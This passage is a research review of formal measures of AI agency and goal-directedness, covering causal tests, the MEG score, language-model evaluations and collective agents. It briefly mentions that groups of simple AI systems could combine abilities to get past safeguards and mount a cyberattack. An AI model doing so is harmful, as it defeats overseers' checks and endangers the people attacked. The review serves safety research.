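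Changing which lever pays Ann while Ben keeps adapting could reveal such an agent. Ann will start setting the switch to the right if she considers how her rule shapes Ben's, but she will not respond if she considers only the effects of individual settings. But this experiment gives up the main advantage of leave-one-out, which is that it rules out indirect effects.

The two versions of Ann reason differently about their own choices, and decision theorists disagree about how an agent should do this. A choice may change how an agent sees itself, how it thinks others see it, and how it sees others who resemble it. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory differ on whether and how these changes should affect the agent's expected utility. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that mechanised causal models can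 distinguish these theories, which suggests that anyone testing for agents may need to specify which decision theory they expect the agents to follow.

The other wrong graph in the 2022 paper comes from agents that share a utility, such as a human and a robot that helps the human pursue their goal. The algorithms merge these agents into one.

### Objections from readers

Many objections to the 2022 paper concern what its graphs cannot represent. An agent may contain other agents, as a firm contains departments with their own targets. Algorithm 2 sorts decisions and utilities into groups that don't overlap, so it can represent the firm as one agent or the departments as several, but it can't place the departments inside the firm. For the same reason, the actor-critic case needs two graphs, one for the components and one for the whole. MacDermott and colleagues list how agency emerges from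 less agentic components as a question for future work.

The algorithms also give a yes-or-no answer. A rule that changes slightly in one extreme experiment counts as a decision just as much as one that responds perfectly to everything. MacDermott and colleagues agree that agency comes in degrees, and they describe eight dimensions. Four of them concern adaptation:

- speed, or how quickly a system adapts, which an experimenter can test with interventions on different timescales
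- effectiveness, or how well it performs after adapting
- robustness, or which changes in its environment it can handle
- retargetability, or which new goals it can take on

The remaining dimensions are the range of options a system has, its influence on the world, how consistently it pursues the same goal across decisions, and whether it tries to preserve itself.

One common measure of effectiveness is *regret*, the gap between a system's performance and the best possible performance. Suppose the cheese moves mostly to the left, so that always going left, the best rule, gets it 70% of the time and always going right gets it 30% of the time. A mouse that learns to go left on 80% of trials gets it 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 62% of the time, so its regret is 0.08. A clockwork toy that always goes right has a regret of 0.40. A mouse that went left on 1% of trials would have almost the same regret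 as the toy, 0.396, but Algorithm 1 would treat its response the same as the first mouse's.

These measures do not form a single scale. MacDermott and colleagues rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat, but AlphaGo pursues its goal more consistently than a human and has far fewer options. They leave open how the dimensions relate and whether one formal theory could cover them all.

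Another objection is that the proofs assume agents move to a new equilibrium as soon as a mechanism changes, without having to learn. Real agents may learn slowly or settle on a rule that isn't optimal. The paper's weaker conditions allow for imperfect rationality, but they don't describe the learning. The forum reader quoted above also pointed out that people and other reflective agents may change a whole policy in response to a single event, and that others may anticipate this. For instance, a firm might abandon its pricing policy after one disastrous day. The event would then affect a mechanism, which the 2022 model does not allow. The bandit derivation avoids this problem by treating earlier rounds as part of the mechanisms, but it works only if the rule has stopped changing by the round the experimenter measures.

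Algorithm 1 is sensitive to noise because it accepts an arrow as soon as one comparison shows a difference, and it may have to make a very large number of comparisons for each pair of variables. If each comparison had a 5% chance of showing a difference that did not exist, the algorithm would find an arrow between almost every pair. Some of these arrows would run from events to mechanisms, so the algorithm would reject the model and stop. A stricter statistical threshold would prevent most of these errors, but it would also hide weak links unless the experimenter collected much more data.

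Everitt was not very worried about such practical problems, because causal influence diagrams were never meant for inferring graphs automatically. He valued them mainly as a way to state the assumptions behind informal arguments clearly enough for people to examine. The recommender example supports his view, because Kenton and colleagues found the problem by asking how the developers had obtained the click predictor, without running an experiment.

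## Degrees of goal-directedness and the observer's choice of frame, 2024 to 2026

The 2022 test counts a mouse as an agent whether it pursues cheese on 80% of trials or on all of them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced this yes-or-no answer with a number. The new measure builds on Dennett's criterion of successful prediction and is how much better one can predict a decision by assuming that it serves a particular goal than by guessing at random.

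### From a goal to a prediction

Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour requires first specifying what behaviour it predicts. MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence, because a single mistake would refute the prediction that the mouse always takes the best action. For each expected utility that a system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves exactly that much. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume nothing beyond the stated constraint, in this case the system's expected utility.

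For a single decision, the resulting policies have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]), summed over options d′

where s is what the system observes, d is an option and U is the utility. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows, better options become more likely, and in the limit the system always picks the best one. Negative values favour worse options.

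*Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, compares the best of these predictions with random guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(D | s) − log(1/n_D) ) ], summed over decisions D

Here π is the system's actual policy and n_D is the number of options at decision D. The first logarithm is higher when the goal makes the system's choices more probable, and the second is the score of a uniform guess.

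MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score of a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes toward it with probability 0.8. There is no ice, so it always ends up where it meant to go. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. The predicted probability of going toward the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2, or about 0.69. Then:

- Average log probability under the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
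- Average log probability under a random guess: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, and one that tossed a coin would score 0.

The score ranges from zero to the sum of log n_D over all decisions, so larger problems allow higher scores. It is zero for any utility that the decision can't affect, and rescaling the utility doesn't change it. A related method for inferring goals from behaviour in effect fixes β at 1. For a mouse that always goes toward the cheese, this gives an average log probability of −0.13. Doubling every utility raises it to −0.018, so the mouse appears to want cheese more because the units changed.

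A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that such a mouse could have a negative score, but they leave out the sign for simplicity.

### Unknown goals

An investigator may suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence users' preferences but not know in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues pick a set of target variables T and take the highest MEG over all utility functions of T. If T records only whether the mouse gets the cheese, a utility function must favour getting it, favour not getting it, or be indifferent.

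The score depends heavily on the choice of target. If T includes the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. A clockwork toy that always runs right would count as perfectly goal-directed toward running right. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would reveal little.

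They also prove a result about intermediate steps. Suppose that S blocks every path between the decision D and the target T, as the mouse's position does on the icy floor. Then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

In their proof, MacDermott and colleagues give each value of S the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it. Any policy then has the same expected utility whether it is calculated from the intermediate steps S or the outcomes T, so a utility function of S can predict at least as much as one of T. The icy-floor mouse therefore looks at least as goal-directed toward its position as toward the cheese. They see this as a practical advantage, because evidence about tomorrow can reveal a goal that concerns next week. But it also means the score doesn't distinguish means from ends, as terminal edges were meant to do.

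### The cliff simulation

When a system makes several decisions in a row, its present choice affects its later ones. MacDermott and colleagues handle this by replacing E[U | d, s] with a value that includes future utility, which they compute backwards from the last decision:

Q_t = E[ U_t + (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q_{t+1}) ]

The method searches for the best β by adjusting it in proportion to the actual policy's expected utility minus the predicted policy's, so β goes up if the system does better than predicted. This finds the best β when the utility function is known. When it is unknown, a small neural network represents it and is adjusted too, but the search can stop at a utility function that isn't the best one, in which case the result is only a lower bound.

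They tested the method in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind blows it one extra square upward with probability 0.3. It receives a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. In one experiment they enlarged the goal and scored the best policy for each size. In another they kept the original reward and made some moves random.

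| Policy | MEG, known utility | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Best policy, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Best policy, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Best policy, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% of moves random | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% of moves random | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% of moves random | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% of moves random | 0.008 | 0.091 |

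Known-utility scores mostly fall as the goal grows, because more policies reach a large goal, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. The small rise at four squares doesn't fit this explanation. Unknown-utility scores stay high because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the real reward does. In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score, presumably because the search missed the best utility function.

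The score drops surprisingly far, from 37.8 to 2.4, when only a tenth of the moves are random. This is probably because the formula assigns much lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones. Random moves near a cliff produce both, so only a low β fits. The score therefore depends on which mistakes a system makes as well as how many.

### Gains and losses compared with the 2022 test

MacDermott and colleagues list several advantages of MEG over the 2022 test, besides measuring degrees of goal-directedness. MEG doesn't require dividing the variables into events and mechanisms. They note that the 2022 algorithms find an agent in the mouse example if the modeller draws mechanism variables, but none if the modeller represents the same facts with ordinary variables. MEG is the same in both cases. It also treats utilities as hypotheses about a system, so the model doesn't have to contain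 them as variables. One can estimate the score from records of what the system did, but only if one can also run other policies in the same environment to find out what a given goal predicts.

MEG's main drawback is that it describes behaviour only under the observed conditions. For example, all three creatures always go right on the original icy floor, which is the best way both to get cheese and to reach the right-hand square. All three, including the clockwork toy, therefore get the maximum score for both goals.

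Changing the consequences separates them again. Suppose the cheese is mostly on the right or mostly on the left, the floor either preserves or reverses most moves, and the four combinations are equally common and visible to the creature. The same formula then gives different scores:

| Creature | Original floor: cheese | Original floor: right-hand square | Four settings: cheese | Four settings: right-hand square |
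|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that wants cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Mouse that wants the right-hand square | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Clockwork toy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros arise because the creature makes the better move for that goal in two of the four settings, which is no better than chance. The theorem about intermediate steps also no longer applies, because the location of the cheese now affects both the mouse's choice and its success. MacDermott and colleagues suggest scoring a system under interventions in this way, but leave it for future work.

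Even with interventions, the two tests would disagree about some systems. A frozen policy that always goes toward visible cheese gets the maximum MEG score on a floor that isn't slippery, but the 2022 definition would attribute its agency to the training that produced it. MEG also can't discover an agent by itself, because someone has to propose the decision and the target first.

### Tests on language models

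Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera wanted a measure that is easier to compute for large neural networks. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, they compare two ways of generating a policy. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a reward function at random and then finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio of its probabilities under the two methods:

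G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

They can't calculate these probabilities directly, so they generate equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability c of having come from a random reward, then G = c / (1 − c), so c = 0.9 gives G = 9. A variant uses sparse rewards, which are zero or nearly zero in most situations, because a policy that does well on them probably has to plan ahead.

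For language models, Xu and Rivera studied sparse training signals instead of sparse rewards. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's open model LLaMA-2-7B on grade-school maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in each answer, and others from only one or ten tokens. Xu and Rivera then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their internal activations. On models fine-tuned on different maths problems, it ranked the one-token models as most sparsely trained, then the ten-token models, then the rest. Xu and Rivera call the results preliminary. The classifier detects how a model was trained, and they don't show that sparsely trained models are more goal-directed than others.

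Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested behaviour instead. They argue that earlier measures, including MEG, confuse trying with succeeding, since a system may fail because it lacks the ability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's capabilities toward a given goal:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

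In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with an error of about 10% per measurement. Two blocks picked at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but reaches only 16.5 cm, its GD is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

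To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues gave it each part of the task separately, such as measuring one block, and then simulated a system that performed every part equally well in the full task. They used four main tasks:

- measuring blocks to find the two tallest
- dividing blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height
- building those towers while 20% of actions went wrong at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appeared
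- doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks and 30 runs of each task. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have done so, given the statistical uncertainty. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

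Long contexts often make models less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues checked whether this explained the results. They led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than on the full task. The models' ranking was similar across the four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still did much worse than its abilities allowed.

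The score depends on the assumption that small tasks require less motivation than large ones. It also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to give short answers may stop measuring because it is pursuing that goal instead. Everitt and colleagues had to leave out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. They also tested only one environment.

Unlike the causal test, GD measures how much of its ability a system uses toward an assigned goal, not whether the system chose its actions for their consequences. A fixed script that measured every block 20 times and stacked the two tallest would have a GD of about 1, because it would use all of its ability in both the small task and the large one. But it would still stack the two tallest blocks if someone began to reward short towers.

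Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the block tests on models released in 2026, although one may exist. The 2025 scores therefore shouldn't be taken to describe current models. The closest later work, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used a new test on GPT-OSS-20B, a model from 2025. The model could see a whole maze in text form and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference.

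One part of this study comes close to the causal test because it changes what an action is good for. In mazes where the model needed a key to get past a locked door, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. Its behaviour thus depended largely, but not entirely, on the key's consequences. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% were toward the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key (71% against 76%). A yes-or-no test would record that the model's decision rule had changed, but not that the useless key still influenced it.

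Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This helps distinguish a model that has lost track of the goal from one that isn't pursuing it, which is hard to do from behaviour alone.

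### Four ways in which agency may depend on a frame

Every measure so far has required someone to choose variables, targets or subtasks. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that no measure could avoid such choices. They use a definition from the philosophy of biology, under which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. In their view, each condition depends on a prior choice by the observer, and together these choices form a *reference frame*.

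The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program that processes images with a neural network could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The best policy for the program can depend on where the boundary lies. Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that each boundary picks out a different system, and say that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

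A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, whereas a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' 2022 algorithms as a causal account of roughly this property, and quote the 2022 paper's statement that discovering an agent is "relative to a frame". For example, the thermometer became a decision when the modeller left out its blueprint, although the two models of it don't contradict each other.

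A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° behaves exactly as if it wanted 20°, and a utility function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. To rule out such goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or useful descriptions. This is a serious problem for anyone who works only from records of behaviour, and MEG's dependence on its target variables is an instance of it. The problem is less serious for an experimenter, who can intervene. Abel and colleagues say that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined "without intervention". If someone rewires the heating so that the 20° setting produces 30°, the broken thermostat will keep choosing the 20° setting, and the causal test will find no goal.

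**Adaptation.** A policy that maps each situation to an action seems adaptive, because its output changes with its input. It also seems fixed, because it always responds to the same situation in the same way. An observer therefore has to decide which changes count as adaptation. Of the four arguments, this one damages the causal test most, because it applies to the test's central idea. It also explains why the language model that reads a notice about the icy floor was hard to classify.

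Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and say they have neither a formal definition of a reference frame nor a proof. They repeatedly call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency depends on the frame. Later they ask which principles for choosing frames are defensible, and suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be one. If so, some frames are better than others, and the choice isn't arbitrary.

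### Whether goals can be measured at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. On their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their examples target MEG. If there is no cheese in the maze, all behaviour is equally good for getting cheese, so they say MEG can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering. They say the same is true if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

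MEG is zero in both cases because every action serves the goal equally well, so the goal doesn't help predict behaviour. A score of zero means there is no evidence for the goal, which seems right when nothing the mouse does could affect whether the goal is met. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. Their better point is that the modeller decides whether two ways into the black hole count as the same outcome.

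Their argument about the detail of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it may want it now or later. Each added detail gives a slightly different goal, and many of these goals predict the same behaviour. In CliffWorld, for example, a utility function for the nearest goal squares fitted the best policy better than the real reward did. An experimenter can separate any two of these goals by creating a situation in which they favour different actions, such as replacing the cheese with another food, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

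Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that try to predict each other. They argue that cycles make such cases intractable, and that game theory helps only if one assumes a great deal about what the mice know. In their example the mice move simultaneously but also observe each other's moves, which is impossible in a single trial. Mechanised games avoid this contradiction by placing the cycle between the mice's decision rules instead of their moves. Equilibria are still hard to compute, but that doesn't show that there is no answer.

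Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical of looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can pursue the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to recognise it. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because different weights can produce the same behaviour, and a goal may be detectable in a network's activations even if it is not detectable in the raw weights. Arghal and colleagues recovered the location of a goal from activations, although the prompt had included that location.

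Rajcic and Søgaard accept these measures as useful tools if people state the assumptions behind them. They also recommend observing how AI systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, but admit that such simulations may go out of date as people find new uses for the systems.

### A definite answer within a frame

A defender of the causal test can accept much of this. Within a frame, though, agency isn't a matter of opinion. Once someone has fixed the variables, the possible interventions and the time allowed for adaptation, each rule either changes under a given intervention or doesn't. If two observers agree on these choices but disagree about whether the clockwork toy responds to the cheese, an experiment can show which of them is wrong.

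The reply gives up the idea that a system can be called an agent without specifying a frame. "The thermostat is an agent" is incomplete, just as "the train is moving at 50 km/h" is incomplete without a reference point. A complete statement would be that the thermostat's rule adapts to its consequences if the designers have time to replace it, but not if they are absent. Both parts of that statement can be true, and their truth doesn't depend on the observer.

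In physics, though, a train's speed in one frame can be calculated from its speed in another if we know how the frames move. Kenton and colleagues offer a partial equivalent. When a modeller leaves out a decision, their algorithms move its label to the variables it directly affects, which explains why the two graphs disagree. They have no similar method for deciding whether a notice belongs to the observations or to the process that sets the rule. In that case the choice of frame determines the verdict, and the defender has to justify that choice by the verdict's purpose.

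The concession matters less for systems that get the same label in every reasonable frame. The clockwork toy is not labelled an agent under any choice of variables that leaves out the person who could rebuild it. A mouse that learns where the cheese has gone is labelled an agent whether one models its position or only its direction and success. The concession matters most for systems with fixed weights that can read about their circumstances, because their label depends on the frame the experimenter chose before the experiment.

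## When several agents amount to one: the theory of 2026

An observer who models a system also chooses a level of detail. The 2022 algorithms can represent a firm as one agent or its departments as several, but they can't show how the two descriptions are related. Jørgensen and colleagues presented a theory of this relationship at a conference in April 2026. They call a group a *collective agent* when treating it as one rational, goal-directed agent correctly predicts its joint behaviour.

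Jørgensen and colleagues consider only a group's behaviour when deciding whether it is an agent, whereas philosophers usually require more, such as shared intentions or something that plays the part of beliefs and desires. A jazz ensemble with no leader could therefore qualify, and so could a market, even though its buyers and sellers want different things. The researchers are mainly concerned that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form an agent with goals and abilities that none of them has alone. For instance, a group might combine individually harmless abilities to get past safeguards and carry out a cyberattack.

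### Agents relative to a goal

The theory needs a definition of an agent that works at any level of detail. It starts from a utility function U and a rationality relation R, which lists the rules that an agent with utility U might adopt in each setting of the other mechanisms. A variable S is an *(R, U)-agent* if its actual rule is always on the list:

F_S(c) ∈ R_S(c) for every setting c of the other mechanisms

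The function F_S determines S's rule from the other mechanisms. If R is best response, the list for c contains the rules with the highest expected utility given c. The cheese-loving mouse on the icy floor is an agent in this sense, with cheese as its utility. The clockwork toy is not an agent with that utility, because "always right" is not on the list when the cheese is mostly on the left.

A constant utility still makes every variable an agent, including the toy, because all rules are equally good under it. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as an (R, U)-agent whose rule differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The mouse meets this condition, but the toy does not because its rule never changes.

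The condition excludes fixed rules but still admits some variables that are not agents in any ordinary sense. Suppose again that the cheese arrives through a hatch with warm air that makes the ice less slippery. The rule for where the mouse ends up then changes with the supply of cheese. That rule is also a best response under a constant utility, so the mouse's position counts as a non-trivial agent even though this utility ranks all outcomes equally. The condition doesn't check whether the rule changes because of the utility. The second terminal-edge test of 2022 does, since the ice becomes less slippery even when the mouse's position has no effect on anything. Anyone using the 2026 definition should therefore check which utility function makes a variable an agent, as well as whether its rule changes.

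### Comparing a detailed model with a coarse one

*Causal abstraction* is the theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 voters and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and all the members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The detailed model has a variable for each vote. The coarse model has only each group's total vote and the winner.

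We can predict the effect of an advertisement on the groups by working out its effect on every voter and adding up the votes, or by using the coarse model directly. The coarse model is faithful if both methods always give the same result.

The example works because the campaign can change only the advertisements. If someone could change only voter 3's vote, it would be unclear which change to the coarse model corresponded to that. So whether one model summarises another depends on which interventions matter to the people using it.

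Jørgensen and colleagues extend this idea to models whose rules respond to one another. The comparison has four steps:

1. Match each coarse variable with a group of detailed variables. The groups can't overlap, and some detailed variables may be left over.
2. Choose a function τ that converts the values in each group into a value of the coarse variable, such as 33 votes into a total.
3. Choose a function ω that converts changes to the group's rules into a change to the coarse variable's rule. Some changes may have no counterpart.
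4. Check that the two models make the same predictions under every change y that has a counterpart, and also when nobody changes anything.

In symbols, the last step requires

P_detailed(τ(V); y) = P_coarse(V*; ω(y))

where V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the coarse ones. If a model has several equilibria, it gives a set of distributions, and the two sets must be identical.

A coarse model that passes is a *mechanised abstraction* of the detailed one. It is also a *strong* abstraction if every possible change to its rules has a counterpart in the detailed model. A group is a collective agent when the variable standing for it is an agent in some valid coarse model.

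Strong abstraction prevents a coarse model from qualifying just by matching the system's undisturbed behaviour, which would be enough if ω gave no change a counterpart. A model of a cheese-loving mouse would then be a valid summary of the clockwork toy, because both go to the right on the original floor. Strong abstraction requires a counterpart for moving the cheese, and the two models give different results once it moves.

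There are still many ways to choose ω. Beckers and Halpern warned that choosing ω separately from τ can hide important differences between two models, and their stricter definitions derive ω from τ. Jørgensen and colleagues require only that ω follow the grouping of variables. They think any further restrictions should depend on the application.

Work on neural networks shows that a match can mean little when the translation is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be mapped onto any algorithm by some translation. They also found perfect matches between a language-processing algorithm and language models with random, untrained parameters. Their theorem is about translating a network's internal states, so it doesn't apply directly to agents' rules, but a similar problem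 affects the voting simulation described below.

### The actor and the critic as one agent

Kenton and colleagues proposed a coarser graph of the actor-critic learner, in which a single agent pursues reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this graph is accurate for a version of the learner with two actions and two states. Their coarse model keeps the action, the state and the reward, with the same values and rules, and leaves out the critic's predictions and the two components' separate utilities.

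Suppose a reward appears with probability 0.2 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 does so with probability 0.8. The chance of a reward is then:

- Action 0: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41
- Action 1: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76

In the detailed model, the critic predicts these two numbers and the actor takes the action with the higher prediction, action 1. In the coarse model, a single agent compares the same two numbers and also takes action 1. Swapping the effects of the actions changes the choice to action 0 in both models. The comparison is the same in both models whatever the probabilities are. Proposition 17 states that the coarse model is a strong abstraction and that its action is a best response with reward as the utility.

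This explains why the system tries to influence the state even though neither component has an incentive to do so. The coarse graph is a valid description, and the usual single-agent analysis of that graph shows the incentive.

The proof assumes that the critic correctly predicts the reward for both actions, including one the actor never takes, so it doesn't cover actor-critic pairs that get stuck with a lower reward. The coarse model also can't represent a change to the critic. If someone tampered with the critic so that it always predicted a higher reward for action 0, the actor would take action 0, but the coarse model would still predict action 1. The single-agent description therefore works for questions about states and rewards, but analysing a faulty critic requires the detailed model.

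### Two agents with the same goal

Two agents can want exactly the same thing and still not amount to one agent. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 if both choose 1, gets 1 if both choose 0, and gets nothing if their choices differ.

If each agent plays a best response to the other, there are two equilibria in which neither randomises. Both may choose 1, or both may choose 0, because neither would gain by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. The detailed model therefore has two solutions and the coarse model has only one, so the coarse model is not a valid abstraction.

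The 2026 theory shows that the 2022 algorithms' merging of agents with a shared utility can lead to a false prediction. For this pair, the merged graph would wrongly imply that the agents never get stuck with the lower payoff.

The result changes under *first-mover rationality*, where each agent chooses its rule on the assumption that the others will adapt to it. To do this, an agent needs beliefs about which parts of the system are agents and what they want. In the example, each agent expects a payoff of 2 from choosing 1, because the other will then choose 1 too, and a payoff of 1 from choosing 0. Both choose 1, as a single agent would, and Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the pair can be seen as a collective agent.

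This conclusion seems to need an extra assumption about ties. Suppose both matching outcomes had a payoff of 2. Each agent would expect the other to match whatever it chose, so one could reasonably choose 0 while the other chose 1. They would get nothing, an outcome a single agent would never choose. Copies of the same AI model might avoid this problem if they all broke ties the same way.

### Groups that cannot be agents

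Jørgensen and colleagues also give conditions under which a group is not an agent. Proposition 16 concerns a strong abstraction and one of its coarse variables, S*. It states that S* is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

1. The translation τ is one-to-one for the direct causes of S*. In other words, the coarse model preserves every difference between the values of the detailed variables that make up those causes.
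2. Every rule in the group that S* stands for is fixed, so it stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

The proof compares two arbitrary settings of the other coarse rules. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting has a counterpart in the detailed model. The group's rules are fixed, so the group responds to any given observation in the same way under both counterparts. The translation doesn't merge different observations, so S* also responds in the same way under both settings. Its rule therefore never changes, so it is not a non-trivial agent. The argument holds for a group of any size.

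The first condition matters because losing detail can make a fixed rule look adaptive. For example, a frozen policy might always go toward cheese it can see, while the coarse model merges "cheese on the left" and "cheese on the right" into the single value "cheese in view". When someone moves most of the cheese from right to left, the coarse variable switches from mostly choosing right to mostly choosing left. Its rule appears to have changed, even though the detailed rule is still "go toward the cheese".

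The same thing could happen if the coarse model moved the sight of the cheese into a group that is not a direct cause of S*. The first condition wouldn't exclude this, because it covers only the direct causes that remain in the coarse model. The proof seems to assume that these causes include everything the group observes, and the proposition should probably include that assumption.

The second condition limits how useful the result is. The proposition does not apply if even one member of a group adapts, and most groups of AI agents that people worry about have members that do. Jørgensen and colleagues present the proposition as a first example and hope for a fuller theory of when collective agency emerges.

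### Five countries and a thousand voters

Real groups rarely match a coarse model exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) argues that high-level models in science are generally only approximate abstractions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore used a simulation to measure how closely countries resemble single agents under different voting systems.

The simulation has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

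a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. Citizens therefore benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but lose from the total. The experimenters intervene by lowering a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a public campaign might.

The coarse model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form, A·q − B·q² − D·Q². If the countries play a Nash equilibrium, each chooses

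q = α/2 − δ·Q, where α = A/B and δ = D/B

The number α reflects how much the country wants to pollute, and δ reflects how much it cuts back when total pollution rises.

The three voting systems are easiest to compare in a single country with three citizens who have the same b and d and whose ideal pollution levels are 1, 2 and 6.

- **Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting** asks citizens to report their preferences and picks the level with the highest total utility, which is 3 here. Payments give citizens a reason to report honestly.
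- **Median voting** picks the middle level, which is 2.
- **Random dictator** picks a citizen at random and uses that citizen's utility function to set the level, so the result may be 1, 2 or 6.

Under VCG voting, each country is exactly a single agent. The sum of its citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, with A, B and D as the sums of the a's, b's and d's. Under median voting, a country acts as its median citizen would, but a tax or a change in foreign pollution can make someone else the median citizen. Under a random dictator, the country's goal depends on which citizen is drawn.

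For VCG and median voting, Jørgensen and colleagues estimated each country's δ by changing preferences only in the other countries and seeing how its pollution varied with the total. For the random dictator, they used an average of the citizens' values, to give the model a better chance. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to all 1,000 citizens' preferences, to predict the five values of α from the changes, and tested it on 500 new sets. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels that occur without intervention, averaged over draws for the random dictator. The table shows the mean absolute error, summed over the five countries.

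| | VCG voting | Median voting | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the coarse model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Reduction in error | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

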